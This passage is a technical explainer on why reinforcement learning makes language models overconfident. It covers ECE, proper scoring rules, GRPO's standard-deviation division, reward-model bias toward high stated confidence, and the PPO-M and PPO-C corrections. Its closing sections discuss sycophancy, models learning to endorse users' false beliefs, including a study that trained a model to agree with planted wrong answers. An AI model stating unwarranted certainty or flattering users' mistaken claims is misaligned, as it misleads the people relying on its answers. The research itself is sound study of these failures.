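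Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that came true:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share that are correct and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% for another 100, of which 58 are right. Its ECE is $0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0.02$, or 0.11. A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence has an ECE of zero.

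### A reward for true probabilities

Suppose the policy states a probability $\hat p$ that an event will happen, and the outcome $a$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The log-likelihood reward is

$$r(\hat p,a)=a\log\hat p+(1-a)\log(1-\hat p)$$

If the policy states probability $\hat p$ for an event whose true probability is $p$, its average reward is $p\log\hat p+(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$. The derivative with respect to $\hat p$, $p/\hat p-(1-p)/(1-\hat p)$, is zero only at $\hat p=p$, so the average reward is highest when the policy states the true probability. When $p$ is 0.7, the average reward is −0.61 for stating 70%, −0.69 for 50%, −0.76 for 90% and −1.39 for 99%.

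A reward with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another, and it penalises the squared error $(a-\hat p)^2$, as GenAC's reward for its critic did.

### Four estimators with the same reward

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models on this reward with PPO, RLOO, GRPO and GRPO without the division. For their first task, they simulated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own true rate of "yes", drawn at random between 0 and 1. A table of adjustable numbers stood in for the language model and output a single token for each question, a probability from 1% to 99%.

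The second task used Qwen3-4B and data from a real experiment in which biologists used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down one gene at a time in human cells. The model had to state the probability, again from 1% to 99%, that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The effect was strong in half the cases in the dataset, and the test used genes the model hadn't seen in training.

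| Method | ECE, synthetic | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

AUROC is the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher stated probability than a random "no" case. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the fault, because any probability above 50% counted as a "yes", whether it was 70% or 99%.

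On the synthetic task, the model trained with GRPO came to state 99% confidence for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. These extreme values account for almost all of the error. True rates above one half average about 75%, 24 points below the stated 99%.

The gene result may overstate how overconfident a careful developer's model would be. GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec tested the model at the same late point as the other methods to see where its predictions would end up. An earlier version would probably have been less overconfident.

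Clipping doesn't explain the result, because calibration barely changed when the researchers varied the clip and the number of updates per batch on the synthetic task. Length division can't explain the gene result either, because they removed it from all four methods.

### How the division shrinks the penalty

All the responses in a group predict the same event, so they share one outcome.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half the responses in a group say 70% and half say 90%. The table gives the rewards and resulting advantages for saying 90%.

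| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Advantage of 90%, mean subtracted | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Advantage of 90%, after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Saying 90% instead of 70% gains a little reward when the event happens and loses about four times as much when it doesn't. Subtracting the mean reward preserves this difference, and the policy learns to say 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation removes it, because the standard deviation is 0.13 when the event happens and 0.55 when it doesn't. The gain and the loss become about equal, and since the event happens more often than not, training favors the more confident prediction.

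Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for GRPO's average advantage in large groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A]\approx \frac{p\,\big(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(1-p)\big(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same quantities when it doesn't. Dividing the two terms by different numbers has the same effect as changing the probabilities. The update pulls the policy towards

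$$\tilde p=\frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1+(1-p)/\sigma_0}$$

which is about 91% in the example.

This target moves as the policy does. If the stated probabilities cluster closely around some value $m$, then $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is about $m/(1-m)$, and

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m}{1-m}$$

When the true probability is 70%, training correctly moves a stated probability of 50% towards 70%. But once the policy reaches 70%, the target becomes 84%, and at 84% the target becomes 93%. The stated probability stops rising only at the highest value the policy can give, which is where GRPO ended up on the synthetic task.

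Bereket and Leskovec expected other strictly proper scoring rules to have the same problem. The formula supports this for closely clustered predictions. Any smooth rule of this kind must give its highest average reward to a prediction of $m$ when the true probability is $m$, which fixes the ratio of $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ at $m/(1-m)$. Switching from log-likelihood to the Brier score therefore wouldn't help.

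The division also changes how much each prompt counts, but here it changes which response to a single prompt training favours.

The derivation doesn't fully apply to a policy that states confidence in its own answers, because a group may then contain both right and wrong answers, and the program divides all their rewards by the same number. The bias should return when the policy gives the same answer every time, since the group is then either all right or all wrong. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state confidence in each sentence they wrote, and got better results without the division. But their main goal was for stated confidence to match how consistently the model gave the same answer, which can differ from how often it is right.

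### Forecasts of real events

Two studies of forecasting also changed the estimator while keeping the reward fixed. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with the Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share was 7.9%.

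Making fewer extreme forecasts isn't necessarily better, since some events are almost certain. The model trained without the division also sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. After more training with penalties for such text, it had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, ran a larger test on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. The model searched news articles and then gave a probability for each possible outcome of an event, often more than two. They trained it with a Brier reward and with a log-likelihood reward, each with and without the division. The table gives the Brier score on new events. Lower is better, and the untrained model scored 0.731.

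| Reward | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training at all. Under the Brier reward, roughly half the gap between the models trained with and without the division came from unusable forecasts, which received the worst possible score. The model trained with the division produced 121 of these out of 3,188 forecasts, compared with 3 for the model trained without it. Under the log-likelihood reward, the counts were 10 and 13, so unusable forecasts can't explain the gap there. Among forecasts that were usable from both models, the share whose top choice was right didn't differ significantly under either reward.

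Ye and colleagues also extend the formula for the target to any number of outcomes, by dividing each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of its rewards and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The distortion can then take forms other than overconfidence. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviation of rewards is twice as large for the first as for the other two. The targets become 33%, 40% and 27%, so the policy would learn to favour the second outcome, although the first is the most likely. In their experiments, however, the forecasts became too extreme.

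### What the PPO result leaves open

Models trained with PPO were well calibrated in Bereket and Leskovec's tests, but they used the unbiased form of GAE, with λ = 1. Their result therefore doesn't rule out miscalibration from critics used at lower λ. The synthetic task couldn't have revealed a problem with any value of λ, because each response was a single token.

If a critic overrates text that states high confidence, a λ below 1 gives the stated number a false advantage. The bound from the GAE error formula suggests that the effect depends on where the number appears. At λ = 0.95, the false advantage can be at most 14% of the critic's largest error if three unfinished states follow the number. If the policy states its confidence first and then writes a 100-token explanation, the limit is over 99%.

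### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Overconfidence can also come from the reward. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added random confidence scores. When they compared two copies of the same response, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, whether the response was good or bad. Preference datasets rarely include stated confidence, so reward models have few examples from which to learn when it is justified.

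Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO with calibrated reward modelling (PPO-M) fine-tunes the reward model on responses with added confidence scores. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, each with a high score $h$ or a low score $l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

The reward model learns to give higher scores to high confidence after the preferred response and to low confidence after the rejected one. This training doesn't require known correct answers, but if both responses are wrong, the loss still favours high confidence in the preferred one.

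PPO with calibrated reward calculation (PPO-C) leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and then adjusts it:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, $\Delta$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $w$ is 2. If $\Delta$ is 10.5, a reward of 11 becomes 11.5 at full confidence and 10.5 at zero confidence. A reward of 10 becomes 9.5 at full confidence and 10.5 at zero.

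PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so it is not a proper scoring rule, and the best confidence is always 0 or 1. A policy that expects an above-average score gets the most reward by claiming certainty, however unsure it is, and even exact advantage estimates would reinforce this. PPO-C also compares scores with a running average over all prompts, so if the reward model scores every response to one prompt low, PPO-C discourages confidence on that prompt even when the answers are right.

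The table shows ECE for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, SciQ tests science, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.093 | 0.461 |
| PPO | 0.173 | 0.068 | 0.425 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.222 | 0.096 | 0.548 |
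| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.027 | 0.399 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.349 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative comparison because only the reward model differed. Both runs included prompts that asked for a confidence score. Correcting the reward model lowered ECE on all three datasets, and accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but here it slightly lowered expected calibration error (ECE). ECE rose only when the training prompts asked for confidence scores. That makes sense, because a reward model can't reinforce high confidence scores that the policy never states.

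The corrections seem to have lowered confidence without making it more informative. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.59 before reinforcement learning and 0.58 after PPO-C. On grade-school mathematics, the PPO-C model got only 10% of its direct answers right and still had an ECE of 0.80, which implies an average stated confidence of about 90%.

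No one appears to have independently replicated PPO-M or PPO-C. Later studies, such as those by Turtel and Ye, score confidence against real outcomes, which avoids the reward model's preference but works only where someone can check the result.

### Telling the two causes apart

Developers can test the estimator by holding the reward fixed and training once with GRPO and once without the division, as Bereket and Leskovec did. They can test the reward by holding the estimator fixed and training once with the original reward model and once with a corrected one, as in the comparison of PPO-M with PPO on the same prompts.

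Either test alone can mislead. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to responses that state high confidence, the division magnifies that difference among otherwise equal responses. Removing the division would therefore make the policy less overconfident after the same number of steps. With enough training, though, the policy could become just as overconfident, because the difference in scores would remain.

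The average reward can also help identify the cause, as in the frozen process example. In the gene experiment, the validation reward fell as GRPO became overconfident, which suggests that the estimator was responsible. Nobody seems to have run both tests on one model with a learned reward model.

### Sycophancy

The same two tests would apply to sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. No published test was found that measures sycophancy under different advantage estimators while holding the reward fixed.

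The derivation for confidence suggests that such a test might find the policy learning to agree with users when it should stay neutral. Suppose users' claims are right 70% of the time and the policy can't tell which ones. Agreeing earns +1 if the claim is right and −4 if it is wrong, and a neutral response earns 0. Agreeing then earns −0.5 on average, so the policy should stay neutral. But if all the responses in a group are to the same claim, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal in size, and the policy learns to agree because claims are right more often than wrong.

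Experiments that changed the reward provide more evidence. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined reinforcement learning against a second preference model. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during training, while a third showed no clear trend. Some kinds had also increased in the paper's main experiment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared 40 GRPO runs that each emphasised or suppressed a particular value with a neutral run. Sycophancy was above the neutral average in 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value and below it in all 20 that suppressed one. Most of the individual differences were within the margin of error, but the pattern across runs is hard to attribute to chance.

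*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether sycophancy affects calibration. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language. Expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the four options, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's stated confidence changed. The comparison model was trained on correct answers with supervised learning, so it differed in training method as well as goal. A GRPO run that rewarded correct answers would have isolated the effect of the reward.
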